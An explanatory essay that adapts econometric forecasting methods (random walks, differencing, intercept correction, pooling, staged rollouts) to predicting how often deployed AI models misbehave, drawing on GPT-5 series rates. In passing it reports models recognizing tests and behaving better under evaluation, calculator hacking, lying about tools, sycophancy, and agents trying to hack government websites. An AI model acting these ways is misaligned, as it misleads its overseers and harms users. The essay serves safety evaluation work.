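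GPT-5.2 could already identify nearly every conventional test when asked, so later models can hardly improve on that ability. Any further drift would have to come from models noticing tests more often without being asked, or from that recognition having a stronger effect on their behavior. Developers can also reduce *a* by making tests more realistic. This would push the gap in the other direction, and forecasts would be too high if the developer kept using the old correction.

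The rates for the GPT-5 series are consistent with this kind of drift but don't establish it. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, the ratio of the hard-prompt failure rate to the deployed rate fell about sevenfold for hate and more than twofold for harassment, so test results improved relative to real use. Rising test awareness would have that effect, but so would training on similar prompts or building the test from earlier models' failures. Because the hard prompts come from real conversations, they should contain fewer signs of a test than invented scenarios do. Williams and colleagues did not measure GPT-5.2's awareness on these prompts, so the published data cannot separate these explanations.

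## Robust forecasting devices

A robust forecasting device is a rule that stops making errors in the same direction soon after a location shift. It relies on the latest observations instead of an average estimated from the whole past, so the forecaster doesn't have to predict the shift or find its cause.

### Replacing the old mean with recent observations

The simplest device is the random walk forecast, which assumes that the next value will equal the last one:

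*x̂*ₜ = *x*ₜ₋₁

This formula contains no long-run mean that could go out of date, but it also ignores everything the forecaster has learned about how the series behaves. Differencing keeps some of that knowledge. The equilibrium-correction model from the econometric theory, without its extra input, gives the forecast:

*x̂*ₜ = θ + ρ(*x*ₜ₋₁ − θ)

Subtracting the model's equation for the previous period from its equation for the current one removes θ:

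*x̂*ₜ = *x*ₜ₋₁ + ρ(*x*ₜ₋₁ − *x*ₜ₋₂)

The last observation now replaces the first θ, and the observation before it replaces the second. In their 2016 overview, Castle and colleagues interpret differencing as replacing the shifted means with highly adaptive estimates. A few periods after a shift, both observations lie near the new mean. The forecaster keeps the old estimate of ρ, even if ρ has changed too. Setting ρ to 1 gives the "double-differenced" device, which projects the latest change forward in full.

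Single observations are noisy, so Castle, Clements and Hendry (2015), in *Robust approaches to forecasting*, studied a wider class of devices that includes smoothed versions. These use an average of the last *n* observations for the first θ and an average of *m* earlier ones for the second:

*x̂*ₜ = (*x*ₜ₋₁ + … + *x*ₜ₋ₙ)/*n* + ρ[*x*ₜ₋₁ − (*x*ₜ₋₂ + … + *x*ₜ₋ₘ₋₁)/*m*]

This is the differenced model when *n* = *m* = 1 and nearly the original model when the averages cover the whole sample, so *n* and *m* set how quickly the forecaster discards old data.

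Hendry and Mizon simulate an economy in which ρ falls from 0.8 to 0.4 for five periods and the long-run mean falls from 50 to 16.7. Their simulation shows how the devices recover. The errors below are average outcomes minus average forecasts.

| Period | Average outcome | Old model | Random walk | Differenced model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | −20.0 | −20.0 | −20.0 |
| 2 | 22.0 | −12.0 | −8.0 | +8.0 |
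| 3 | 18.8 | −8.8 | −3.2 | +3.2 |
| 4 | 17.5 | −7.5 | −1.3 | +1.3 |
| 5 | 17.0 | −7.0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 6 (ρ back to 0.8) | 23.6 | 0 | +6.6 | +7.0 |
| 7 | 28.9 | 0 | +5.3 | 0 |

All three methods make the same error in the first period because none has an observation from after the shift. The differenced model then forecasts too low because it projects the first large fall forward with the old ρ, but its error shrinks quickly. When the economy returns to its old equation in period 6, the old model is right again and both devices forecast wrongly, as they do after every shift.

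Hendry and Mizon also ran the simulation with random noise and a differenced model that left out the input *z*. They measured accuracy by the root mean square error, which reflects both bias and scatter. Over all ten forecasts, the error was 5.5 for the differenced model and 6.6 for the old model. Excluding the first forecast, which both models got badly wrong, the errors were 2.0 and 3.8.

### The cost when nothing shifts

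Castle and colleagues compare robust devices to insurance. The forecaster pays a premium in larger random errors and benefits when the mean moves.

If nothing changes, the original model's error is the new noise εₜ, with variance σ². The differenced model starts from the last observation, which contains its own noise, so its error is εₜ − εₜ₋₁. This doubles the variance and increases the typical error by about 41%. A random walk adds less error in a slow-moving series. Its error variance is 2σ²/(1 + ρ), which is 1.11σ² when ρ is 0.8.

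In Hendry and Mizon's simulation without a shift, differencing raised the root mean square error by less, from 0.87 to 1.0. But these figures come from a single run of ten forecasts, which is too short to measure the increase precisely.

Smoothing reduces the extra forecast error when no shift occurs, but slows recovery after one. Suppose the observations are independent and scatter around a mean with variance σ². Forecasting with the last observation alone gives an error variance of 2σ², and forecasting with the average of the last four gives 1.25σ². After a shift, that average still includes old observations, so its bias is the full size of the shift in the first period, then three quarters, a half and a quarter of it in the next three.

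The extra error variance is worth accepting only if the shift is large enough. In the same example, a forecaster who keeps the old mean after a shift of size δ has a mean squared error of σ² + δ². A forecaster who uses the last observation has a mean squared error of 2σ² from the second period after the shift. Using the last observation is then better only if δ is larger than σ, the standard deviation of the noise. Castle and colleagues similarly report that their devices improve accuracy when the shift is large relative to the noise.

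### Tests on UK output and unemployment

Castle and colleagues tested the devices on the two UK series from the 2008 recession, only one of which shifted. The main standard model was a vector autoregression, which forecasts several series together from past values of all of them. The differenced version used the same estimated coefficients. The table gives errors in percentage points for annual output growth from 2008 to mid-2011 and the unemployment rate from 2009 to 2014. A negative bias means the forecasts were too high.

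| Method | Output: bias | Output: root mean square error | Unemployment: bias | Unemployment: root mean square error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector autoregression | −1.21 | 2.04 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Differenced vector autoregression | −0.02 | 1.14 | −0.24 | 1.10 |
| Random walk | −0.11 | 1.61 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Double-differenced | −0.03 | 1.16 | −0.30 | 1.05 |
| Smoothed over two periods | −0.06 | 1.35 | −0.26 | 1.01 |
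| Smoothed over four periods | −0.09 | 1.80 | −0.28 | 1.03 |
| Average of all methods | −0.44 | 1.16 | −0.16 | 1.00 |

For output, differencing removed nearly all the bias and cut the root mean square error by 44%. The random walk also removed most of the bias, but its errors in individual quarters were larger. Castle and colleagues conclude that the old model's estimates were still useful once differencing removed the outdated means. Smoothing over four quarters did worst among the robust devices, probably because output fell and recovered too fast for a year-long average.

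Hendry and Mizon got a similar result with a simpler model of UK output. Differencing halved the root mean square error over the first five quarters of the recession. The remaining error was still about three times what one would expect from the device's fit to earlier data, because the fall in output was larger than any in the sample.

When Castle and colleagues differenced four standard models for forecasting unemployment, the root mean square error rose each time, by between 22% and 43%. The random walk did better than all the differenced versions, but three of the four standard models beat it. There were only six annual forecasts, so the exact ranking means little, but the direction of the results agrees with the theory.

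The ranking changed in periods when unemployment did shift. From 1944 to 1949, the random walk and the double-differenced device forecast best. From 1975 to 1980, the double-differenced device and a vector autoregression with its last error added back did best. A forecaster can't know beforehand which kind of period is coming, and Castle and colleagues leave predicting the best method to future research.

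### How much of the past to use

Later work has concentrated on the choice between fast adaptation and low noise. *Smooth robust multi-horizon forecasts* (Martinez, Castle and Hendry, 2022) shows that simple rules such as the random walk amount to local estimates of a long-run relationship. Smoothing those estimates keeps most of the adaptability with less noise, especially for forecasts several periods ahead. When applied to UK productivity and ten-year US government bond yields, the method greatly reduced the persistent errors in forecasts from economic models and professional forecasters.

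A standard model can also become robust by accident. Castle and colleagues' crude model of monthly UK output forecast well after the lockdowns. They attribute this to the unmodeled shift, which had pushed the model's estimate of ρ toward 1 and so made its forecasts close to those of a random walk.

*SynForecast* (Sprangers, Challu et al., 2026) isolated the effect of a shift's timing using 300 artificial monthly series of 144 observations each, and copies of them with a single jump of three standard deviations added. Three methods forecast the last 18 months of both versions. The first repeated the value from the same month a year earlier, so only a jump in the year before the forecast affected it. The second, a neural network that used only the latest 18 observations, did badly when the jump fell inside that window and was almost unaffected by earlier jumps. The third, exponential smoothing,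 used the whole history but gave recent observations more weight. It handled a jump six months before the forecast much better than the other two. A method can therefore recover quickly from a shift without discarding old data, as long as the weight it gives that data falls quickly enough.

*Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) compares windows of different lengths in simulations with abrupt breaks. Forecasts from the latest 250 observations beat those from the latest 750 on most measures, and both beat forecasts from the full history. The shorter window gave noisier estimates. An adaptive method that chose the window length from the data had the lowest mean squared error in all three settings when forecasting the size of rare large losses.

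Developers face the same choice when they sample conversations for a deployment simulation. OpenAI drew its conversations for the GPT-5.4 forecast from about seven weeks of traffic. If users had changed their habits two weeks before the end of that window, only about two sevenths of the sample would have reflected the change. A company with ChatGPT's traffic can collect 100,000 replies in far less than a week. For a behavior that occurs 60 times per 100,000 replies, the random error in such a sample is about 13%, so a short window loses little precision. For a behavior that occurs once per 100,000, the developer would expect only one case and would need a longer window or a larger sample.

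### The previous-rate forecast as a random walk

The previous-rate forecast, which was about as accurate as deployment simulation for GPT-5.4, treats the rate as a random walk from one model to the next. Two other devices can also be tested on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 using the rates that Williams and colleagues published for nine kinds of prohibited content, giving 18 forecasts per device.

| Device | Forecast for a new model | Average factor error |
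|---|---|---|
| Random walk | Last model's rate | 1.57 |
| Smoothed | Geometric mean of the last two models' rates | 1.45 |
| Double-differenced | Last model's rate, changed again by the last proportional change | 2.7 |

The averages are geometric means. The smoothed forecast was closer to the actual rate than the random walk in only ten of the 18 cases, so its advantage may be due to chance. The double-differenced forecast failed much more clearly. For hate, the deployed rate rose from 11 to 38 per 100,000 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Projecting the same proportional increase forward gives 127 for GPT-5.2, but the actual rate was 18.

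The double-differenced device suits a quantity that drifts steadily in one direction. In the hypothetical example of rising evaluation awareness, forecasts based on the previous model's test-deployment gap were too low by factors of 1.27 and 1.36 for the last two models. If the developer had instead projected the latest change in the gap forward, those factors would have been 1.05 and 1.08. However, nobody has published a series of real gaps that moves this steadily, and the deployed rates for the GPT-5 series clearly don't move steadily.

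A deeper weakness of forecasting once per release is that the developer has no time to recover from a bad forecast. The economists made 14 quarterly forecasts of output around the recession, so they could recover after the first bad one. Each new AI model may bring its own shift, and a developer who uses only the previous model's rate is always in the first period of the table, before any device has an advantage. To recover, the developer needs several observations of the new model before the next one replaces it.

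### A staged rollout

In a staged rollout, the developer releases a new model to a small share of users and then widens access in steps. At each step, the developer observes how the model behaves with real users, and a random-walk forecast uses the latest observation as its prediction for the next step.

Suppose a product produces 10 million replies a day. The old model harassed users in 20 of every 100,000 replies, so the developer forecasts the same rate for the new model. The new model's true rate is 60 per 100,000. For the first three days, the developer gives the new model to a random 1% of traffic and grades 50,000 of its replies. At the old rate, that sample would contain about 10 harassing replies, but the developer can expect to find about 30.

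If bad replies occur independently, a model with the old rate would produce 20 or more in the sample about 0.3% of the time, and the new model would produce fewer than 20 about 2% of the time. A rule of pausing at 20 would therefore rarely go wrong. A count of 30 gives a new forecast of 60 per 100,000, with a 95% interval of roughly 40 to 86. The developer can then decide on the next stage using a forecast near the true rate instead of one that is a third of it.

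Over those three days, the new model writes 300,000 replies, about 180 of them bad. If the developer released it to everyone at once, it would write 30 million replies, about 18,000 of them bad.

The benefit depends on grading enough replies. With a sample of 5,000, the developer would expect one bad reply at the old rate and three at the new one, which is too small a difference to act on. The first users also need to resemble the later ones. Volunteers who like to try new models may bring harder tasks or be more careful with permissions, so the rate can shift again when access widens. Random assignment avoids this problem, but even a random sample won't reveal a failure within three days if it takes weeks of use to develop.

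A rollout also helps only with behavior that the developer measures. A longer trial alone would not have been enough to catch the flattery in the GPT-4o update, because OpenAI was not measuring it. The trial of the August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 on real users gave useful information because OpenAI was measuring bad replies about self-harm.

### The first days of a release

Robust devices are weakest immediately after a release. Hendry and Mizon prove that in the first period after a shift, the differenced model has the same bias as the model it replaces. The newer methods that Castle, Doornik and Hendry proposed for the Bank of England have the same limit. In INET Oxford's *Bank of England mis-forecasts spur development of new methods*, Castle describes the methods' forecasts as very accurate "other than immediately after each unmodelled shift".

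For an economist, this means one or two bad forecasts, but an AI developer may see most of the harm in the first period. Grok's extremist replies lasted 16 hours, so a forecast updated from weekly data would have come too late. There is also little published evidence about this period, because Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.4's behavior only from the seventh day after release.

A staged rollout reduces the harm in the first period but cannot eliminate it. In the example, about 180 bad replies reach users before the developer corrects the forecast. That may be acceptable if the replies are merely rude, but not if each one erases a company's database or gives working help with a biological weapon. For such behavior, the first observed case may be the disaster the developer wanted to prevent, so the developer has to base the decision to release on evidence from before the rollout and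 on safeguards that limit what the model can do.

Deployment simulation supplies some of this evidence because it shows the new model's replies before any user sees them. It predicted GPT-5.4's large increase in lying about tools, which the previous-rate forecast could not have done before release. But simulation cannot replace observation, because it simulates the old model's users. If people use the new model differently from the first day, both forecasts will miss the change.

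The digital bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents both in simulation and with real customers. According to *Screen Before You Serve*, its developers first ran simulated conversations with the agents, completing batches of 100 in under ten minutes. These runs exposed failed tool calls and a server that lacked the software needed to interpret the agent's tool requests. The bank then evaluated the remaining candidates with real customers and used the outcomes to decide what to deploy. Developers can use simulation to fix such faults before customers encounter them, and use the live evaluation to find problems that appear only with real customers.

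### Pooling forecasts

A developer with both a simulation and a previous rate can choose one or average them. Averaging forecasts from different methods, which economists call pooling, has a good record. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (Liu and Vasnev, 2026) revisits the classic example, in which two methods were used to forecast air travel in each month of 1953. The two methods' forecasts had mean squared errors of 196 and 188, while the simple average of the forecasts had a mean squared error of 150.

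Pooling forecasts works when their errors cancel. In July, one method's error was −24 and the other's was +10, so the average missed by 7. In March, the errors were 18 and 24, and the average missed by 21. A location shift tends to produce errors with the same sign, as in March, because every method that relies on the old mean misses in the same direction.

The UK output forecasts show both effects. Castle and colleagues averaged 12 methods, four of which had no protection against a shift at the end of the sample. The pooled forecast had a bias of −0.44 points, roughly the average of the 12 biases. Its root mean square error of 1.16 was still well below the methods' average of 1.50. Pooling protected the forecasters from picking the worst method, but it never came first or second in the team's comparisons.

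More elaborate weights may not help. Liu and Vasnev note that simple averages have repeatedly beaten schemes that give more weight to methods with smaller and less correlated errors, partly because the forecaster has to estimate the weights from limited data. Such schemes should do better in theory, but a developer with only a few earlier releases to learn from has little reason to depart from equal weights.

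For GPT-5.4, pooling the simulated rate and the previous rate by taking their geometric mean would have made little difference. The average factor error across the 20 behaviors is 1.74 for the pooled forecast, 1.75 for simulation alone and 1.80 for the previous rate. The pooled forecast would have missed by more than a factor of two for four behaviors, compared with five for simulation and seven for the previous rate. For calculator hacking, it would have been too low by a factor of 8, compared with 21 for simulation and 3.2 for the previous rate.

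The gain is small because the two forecasts usually missed in the same direction. Both were too low for 11 behaviors and too high for five, and they missed in opposite directions for only three. Both relied on GPT-5.2 traffic, so a change in what users asked for could have skewed them in the same direction. A forecast from another source, such as the first stage of a rollout, would be more likely to have errors that offset theirs.

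## Intercept correction

When a forecasting method keeps missing in the same direction, a forecaster can keep the method and add a recent forecast error to its next forecast. This is called intercept correction. If a model predicted 50 and the outcome was 40, the error is −10, so the forecaster subtracts 10 from the model's next prediction. The name refers to the intercept, the constant term in an equation, because adding a fixed amount to a forecast has the same effect as adding it to the intercept.

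### Adding the last error

The equilibrium-correction model with no extra input gives the forecast:

*x̂*ₜ = θ + ρ(*x*ₜ₋₁ − θ)

Its error in the previous period was:

*e*ₜ₋₁ = *x*ₜ₋₁ − θ − ρ(*x*ₜ₋₂ − θ)

Adding this error to the new forecast gives:

*x̂*ₜ + *e*ₜ₋₁ = *x*ₜ₋₁ + ρ(*x*ₜ₋₁ − *x*ₜ₋₂)

The long-run mean θ cancels, leaving the differenced model, one of the robust devices. In Hendry and Mizon's simulated economy, the old model forecasts 34 for the second period after the shift, and its last error was −20. Adding that error gives a corrected forecast of 14, the same as the differenced model's. The average outcome is 22. Castle and colleagues prove the same result for systems of several related series in their 2016 overview.

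Intercept correction and differencing are the same method here, so they have the same strengths and weaknesses. When Castle and colleagues applied the correction to a model that forecast UK output growth from its own past values, the average error for 2008 to mid-2011 shrank from −1.13 to −0.10 percentage points. The root mean square error fell from 1.65 to 0.98, the lowest of the 13 methods they compared. For unemployment, the correction harmed the forecasts as much as differencing did.

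Whether the correction helps depends on the correlation φ between successive errors. If the errors average zero and have variance σ², the corrected forecast's error is *e*ₜ − *e*ₜ₋₁, which has variance 2σ²(1 − φ). This is smaller than σ² only if φ is above 0.5. Adding only the fraction φ of the last error would give a lower variance, but the forecaster would need a long record to estimate φ.

### From "add factors" to a theory

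Economists used intercept corrections for decades before anyone explained why they worked. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026), in *A Novel Approach to Forecasting After Large Forecast Errors*, recall that critics in the 1960s called them "ad hoc factors" and "con adjustments". Economists who wanted a more respectable name called them judgmental adjustments. Lawrence Klein wrote in 1971 that he had used "add factors" based on recent errors, but he seems not to have investigated why they helped. Wallis and colleagues suggested in 1986 that such adjustments made forecasts more accurate, and Turner reported mixed success in 1990.

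One objection to intercept correction was that a good model shouldn't need adjusting. Hendry himself raised it at a meeting of the US Federal Reserve, where Peter Hooper had used add factors in his forecasts.

Hendry changed his mind in 1991, while advising a parliamentary inquiry into the British Treasury's poor forecasts. In the interview *Economic Forecasting in Theory and Practice* (Ericsson, 2016), he traces the failure to a 1986 law that made credit easier to obtain. Consumers borrowed heavily and for about three years spent more than they earned, while the Treasury's equilibrium-correction models kept forecasting a return to the old relation between income and spending. The models drew on Hendry's research, and he considers the poor forecasts partly his fault. The inquiry received dozens of after-the-fact evaluations, but Hendry found almost no theory of economic forecasting behind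 them.

Clements and Hendry (1996), in *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change*, proved that if the intercept changes once, before the forecast begins, adding the last error at every step gives unbiased forecasts. Suppose each value is the intercept plus 0.8 times the previous value, plus random noise, and the intercept rises from 10 to 12. The long-run mean then moves from 50 to 60. If the latest value is 55, the next two will average 56 and 56.8, but the old equation forecasts 54 and 53.2. Its last error averages 2, and adding 2 at both steps gives the correct averages. A forecaster who corrects only the first step gets 56 and then 54.8, because the old equation pulls the second forecast back toward 50.

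This answers Hendry's earlier objection, since a model can have the right slopes and still need a new intercept. But the proof assumes a single change that has already happened. Clements and Hendry expected these conditions to hold only roughly in practice, so they also considered corrections that fade over time or use the average of several recent errors. They tested these corrections on models of UK wages, prices and unemployment, using data up to Margaret Thatcher's election in 1979 to forecast the 1980s. They concluded that correction could improve models of this kind, though reducing bias might increase variance.

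Castle and colleagues write in their overview that many forecasts failed even though forecasters had corrected them, and that a correction can worsen the effect of a break.

### What one large error can mean

Intercept correction is difficult partly because a single large error can have several causes, each needing a different correction. Suppose a forecaster expects a price index to stay at 100, but it rises to 102.

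| Cause of the error | Next value | Value after that | Right correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier or measurement error | 100 | 100 | None |
| Level shift | 102 | 102 | Add 2 each time |
| New steady trend | 104 | 106 | Add 4, then 6 |
| New trend that slows down | 103.2 | 104 | Add 3.2, then 4 |

The slowing trend in the last row follows the logarithm of time, so its first three values are proportional to log 2, log 3 and log 4. All four causes give the same first observation, but ordinary intercept correction, which adds 2 each time, is right only for the level shift. It would add a second error after a harmless outlier, and it would fall further behind a new trend over time.

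A second observation usually narrows down the possible explanations for a missed forecast, and Castle, Doornik and Hendry's method relies on this. When a forecast misses by a statistically significant amount, they add a variable to the model that equals 1 in that month and 0 in every other. This variable absorbs the error and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, so the next forecast still follows the old trend. If the first error was an outlier, the next forecast should be about right. If the next forecast misses by more in the same direction, a new trend has probably begun.

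Forecasters then try to replace the separate monthly corrections with one trend, steady or slowing, that starts at the break. If adding the trend to the model makes the monthly corrections statistically unnecessary, the trend explains the errors well. Forecasters can test a level shift the same way, and they keep the chosen version until another large error appears.

In 10,000 simulated series of 80 observations each, the first observation revealed a break more than 90% of the time when the trend's growth rate changed by at least four times the standard deviation of the noise. A change half that size took two observations to detect. A test at the 1% level gave false alarms in about 1% of the series with no break.

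In the simulations, one observation was enough to estimate a trend that gave the best forecasts after a large break, but two were needed after a moderate break. When there was no break, adding a trend made the forecasts somewhat worse, especially if it was estimated from only one observation.

### UK inflation from 2021 to 2024

Castle, Doornik and Hendry applied the method to UK consumer prices, month by month, as if they were forecasting at the time. They began with data from 2010 to March 2021 and a simple model of the price level, with a constant, a trend and ten earlier changes in the trend. The model initially implied inflation of about 0.85% a year. Annual inflation then rose to more than 9% in late 2022, after post-pandemic supply problems and an energy crisis caused by Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

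The method found four changes in the trend.

| Months with large errors | Correction | Forecast to | Root mean square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| April and May 2021 | Upward trend that slows | September 2021 | 0.15% |
| October and November 2021 | Steady upward trend | March 2022 | 0.40% |
| April and May 2022 | Upward trend that slows | September 2023 | 0.47% |
| October 2023 | Downward trend that slows | March 2024 | |

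The third correction, which used the errors of April and May 2022, gave the most impressive result. With it, the team forecast prices 16 months ahead, through the peak in annual inflation and its first eight monthly falls. A model with three upward corrections could forecast falling inflation because annual inflation compares each month's prices with those of a year earlier. Once the earlier prices had also risen steeply, a slower rise in prices meant lower inflation. The forecasts were slightly too high from July 2023, and a formal test rejected the model over the whole period, but the forecasts stayed close to the actual path.

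For the last change, the team chose and estimated the new trend from a single error. They warn that this is risky because an outlier would have looked the same. In this case it worked, and the forecasts had a root mean square error of 0.43% when data for April to August 2024 became available.

Over the three years the method made seven large errors, two at each of the first three breaks and one at the last. Without the corrections, the same model would have kept forecasting low inflation throughout the surge. But the team already knew the outcomes when they did this exercise, and they had to choose the shape of each trend and an earlier starting date for the second. The study is good evidence that a few errors can be enough for a useful correction, but weaker evidence that a forecaster in 2021 would have made all the same choices.

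A developer has the same problem after a bad forecast, but with far fewer observations. If a behavior occurs in deployment at twice the forecast rate, the cause may be a news event that briefly changed what users asked, or a lasting fault in the simulation. The gap may also be growing with each release, as it would if successive models recognized more of the tests. Each release provides only one observation, so waiting for a second error could take months.

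### Correcting the GPT-5 series forecasts

Unlike economists, developers can measure the simulated environment's error shortly before a release by replaying the old model's past conversations, with the old model responding again. They can then remove that error from the forecast for the new model.

Williams and colleagues did not publish forecasts corrected in this way, but the corrected forecasts can be calculated from their figures for nine kinds of prohibited content. For each release, they give the old model's real and simulated rates and the new model's simulated rate. They do not define the old model's simulated rate, but it almost certainly comes from replaying that model's own conversations. Their charts include such replays, and the old models' simulated rates differ from the forecasts for the same models. For example, GPT-5.1's simulated harassment rate is 38.6 per 100,000 as a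 forecast but 34.2 as the old model in the comparison with GPT-5.2.

Let *F* be the new model's simulated rate, *S*₀ the old model's simulated rate and *R*₀ the old model's real rate. Since rates differ so much in size, the correction multiplies instead of adding:

corrected forecast = *F* × *R*₀/*S*₀

In logarithms, this adds the simulation's last error to the new forecast. The formula can also be written as *R*₀ × *F*/*S*₀, the previous rate multiplied by the change the simulation predicts. This is again equivalent to differencing, because the corrected forecast takes only the change from the simulation and the level from real use.

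For harassment, GPT-5.2's real rate was 56.0 per 100,000 and its simulated rate was 37.6. Multiplying GPT-5.4's simulated rate of 36.5 by 56.0/37.6 raises the forecast to 54.4, much closer to the realized rate of 63.4. For help with non-violent crime, GPT-5.2's real rate was 13.2 and its simulated rate was 19.7, so the same correction lowers GPT-5.4's forecast from 12.0 to 8.0. The realized rate was 11.4, so the uncorrected forecast was more accurate.

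The next table gives the geometric mean of the factor errors over the nine kinds of content.

| Forecast | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous rate | 2.40 | 1.49 | 1.65 |
| Simulation | 1.43 | 2.11 | 1.48 |
| Corrected simulation | 1.77 | 1.86 | 1.39 |

This illustration uses rounded rates and was calculated after the outcomes were known. The correction made the forecasts for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 more accurate and those for GPT-5.1 less accurate. Over all 27 forecasts, the average factor error was 1.64 without the correction and 1.66 with it. The correction improved 13 forecasts, worsened 13 and left one unchanged.

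Extremism accounts for nearly all of the increase in error that the correction caused in the GPT-5.1 forecasts. GPT-5's real rate for extremism was 0.1 per 100,000, compared with 0.7 in the simulation. The correction therefore divided GPT-5.1's simulated rate by seven, from 1.3 to about 0.2, but the real rate was 2.0. Without extremism, the average factor error for GPT-5.1 is 1.41 before the correction and 1.42 after it. A rate of 0.1 per 100,000 in a sample of about 200,000 conversations can come from only a few flagged replies, so the ratio behind the correction was mostly noise.

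The correction also adds noise to forecasts for more common behaviors, because it combines the errors of three measured rates. If each rate came from a separate sample of 100,000 replies, the random error in the forecast would rise from about 17% to about 27% for harassment in GPT-5.4, and from about 43% to about 74% for self-harm, whose rates were around 5 per 100,000. The real increase may be smaller, because both simulated rates come from the same conversations and some of their errors should cancel.

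### Which errors persist

The correction helped most clearly with harassment, where the simulation underestimated the rate for all three new models and the correction moved each forecast closer to the outcome. For help with non-violent crime, the correction was useful at first but soon made forecasts worse. Rates in the table are per 100,000 replies.

| New model | Harassment: simulated | Harassment: corrected | Harassment: realized | Non-violent crime: simulated | Non-violent crime: corrected | Non-violent crime: realized |
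|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 38.6 | 44.9 | 70.4 | 21.3 | 23.7 | 23.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.2 | 60.1 | 56.0 | 22.3 | 17.3 | 13.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.5 | 54.4 | 63.4 | 12.0 | 8.0 | 11.4 |

For non-violent crime, the correction improved the first two forecasts but made the third worse. A developer who had seen only the first two releases would have had good reason to use it on the third.

A correction helps if the old error, measured in logarithms, has the same sign as the new one and is less than twice as large. For harassment, the replays of the old models were too low by factors of 1.2, 2.1 and 1.5, and the forecasts for the new models were too low by factors of 1.7 to 1.9. The old errors varied in size, but all of them met both conditions, so the correction helped. For non-violent crime, the replay of GPT-5.2 was too high by a factor of about 1.5, but the forecast for GPT-5.4 was too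 high by only 5%, so the correction made the forecast worse.

The more traditional correction would have used the error in the last published forecast instead of the error in a replay. This works much worse here, with an average factor error of 2.4 for GPT-5.2 and 2.5 for GPT-5.4. For example, the simulation predicted a rate of help with violent crime of 6.2 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2, but the real rate was 24.9, four times as high. Applying the same factor to GPT-5.4 would have raised its forecast to 64, when the uncorrected forecast of 15.9 already matched the real rate.

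The replay would have given a reason not to make that correction. When GPT-5.2 answered its own users' conversations in the simulation, its rate was 26.2, close to the real 24.9. The simulation was therefore accurate for this behavior, and the earlier miss must have come from a different mix of conversations or from chance. A developer can sometimes use a replay to tell a lasting fault from a temporary one in an afternoon, without waiting for more data.

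A replay cannot show whether the new model will react to the simulated environment as the old one did. A simulated browser that suppresses calculator hacking in GPT-5.2 may suppress it more strongly in GPT-5.4, or not at all. A correction can also go out of date when engineers improve the simulation. OpenAI expects realism to be easier to improve than the match between past and future conversations, and it has already fixed the main suspected fault. Applying the old correction to the repaired simulation would introduce an error in the opposite direction. The developer should replay the old model with the same version of the simulation used for the new forecast.

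Intercept correction does not explain the fault, either. In the interview with Ericsson, Hendry points out that correction changes the accuracy of a model's forecasts but not its implications for policy. The same applies when a developer uses a simulation to compare a model with and without a new safeguard. If the simulation predicts that the safeguard will halve harassment, multiplying both harassment rates by 1.5 leaves the predicted reduction at one half. If the simulated environment exaggerates the safeguard's effect, the correction will not reveal the error.

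### Correcting a forecast downward

A correction that lowers a forecast of misbehavior deserves more suspicion than one that raises it, because it can lead developers to release a model they would otherwise have delayed.

Suppose a developer delays any release for which it forecasts more than 10 replies per 100,000 that help with non-violent crime. The simulated rate of 12.0 for GPT-5.4 would have delayed its release. The corrected forecast of 8.0 would have allowed the release, and the realized rate of 11.4 would have exceeded the limit.

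Among the 27 forecasts for the GPT-5 series, the correction raised 13 and lowered 13. Nine of the increases made the forecast more accurate, while nine of the decreases made it less accurate. For self-harm in GPT-5.2, the simulation predicted a rate of 1.3 per 100,000, already far below the actual 5.0, and the correction lowered the forecast to about 1.0.

Using only the upward corrections would have given average factor errors of 1.39, 1.90 and 1.35 for the three releases, lower than the uncorrected simulation's each time. But such a rule is easy to find after seeing the outcomes. The simulation underestimated misbehavior in 18 of the 27 cases, so almost any method of raising the forecasts would have looked good. If a future simulation tends to overestimate misbehavior, using only upward corrections would make its forecasts worse.

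Correcting only upward also builds caution into the forecast, so users can no longer tell how much misbehavior the developer expects. If the forecasts are usually too high, people may learn to discount them. It is better to publish the most accurate forecast and put the caution into the release decision, for example by requiring both the raw and the corrected rate to be below the limit. With a limit of 10, GPT-5.4 would have failed this test for non-violent crime, because its raw rate was 12.0.

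A developer may still have good reasons to correct downward, such as the false alarms that OpenAI suspected in its simulation of GPT-5.5. If a check confirms the fault, the developer can repair the simulation and run it again, which is safer than multiplying the result by a number from an earlier release. If repair is impossible, replays of several models with errors in the same direction would be better evidence for a correction than a replay of one model.

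Settling the correction procedure early is important because a company that wants to release a model will more easily find reasons to distrust a high forecast than a low one. If it chooses the correction after seeing the simulated rates, it can pick the version that favors release without anyone acting dishonestly. Registering the formula in advance, along with the minimum number of cases needed to use it, would remove much of that freedom.

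Castle and colleagues found that correction can improve forecasts enough to hide the start of a new trend. They suggest that a forecasting agency could publish the corrected forecast and keep a record of the uncorrected one. A developer could use such a record to see whether its simulation was becoming more realistic or whether the correction was hiding an error that grew with each release.

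## Rare and previously unseen behavior

Intercept correction and the robust devices both start from an observed error, so a developer can't use them for a behavior that has never occurred. Some behaviors have not occurred because they are very rare, and a larger test might find them. Others were impossible before the release, so earlier data can't contain them. Either kind can do serious harm the first time it occurs. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) mentions AI agents that tried to hack government websites while doing ordinary data retrieval.

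### Three kinds of unpredictability

*Unpredictability in Economic Analysis, Econometric Modeling and Forecasting* (Hendry and Mizon, 2014) distinguishes three reasons why an outcome can surprise a forecaster. Intrinsic unpredictability is random variation within a known distribution. Instance unpredictability arises when extreme outcomes are rare but possible, so the forecaster may know how likely one is but not when it will happen or how large it will be. Extrinsic unpredictability arises when the distribution shifts without warning.

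The Oxford Martin School illustrates three kinds of unpredictability with dice. Rolling three sixes in a row, which happens about once in 216 tries, is an example of intrinsic unpredictability. Ten sixes in a row come up about once in 60 million tries, but someone would probably roll them if a billion people played every day, which is instance unpredictability. Extrinsic unpredictability is when the calculated odds are wrong, for example because a cheat has hidden a magnet that makes sixes more likely.

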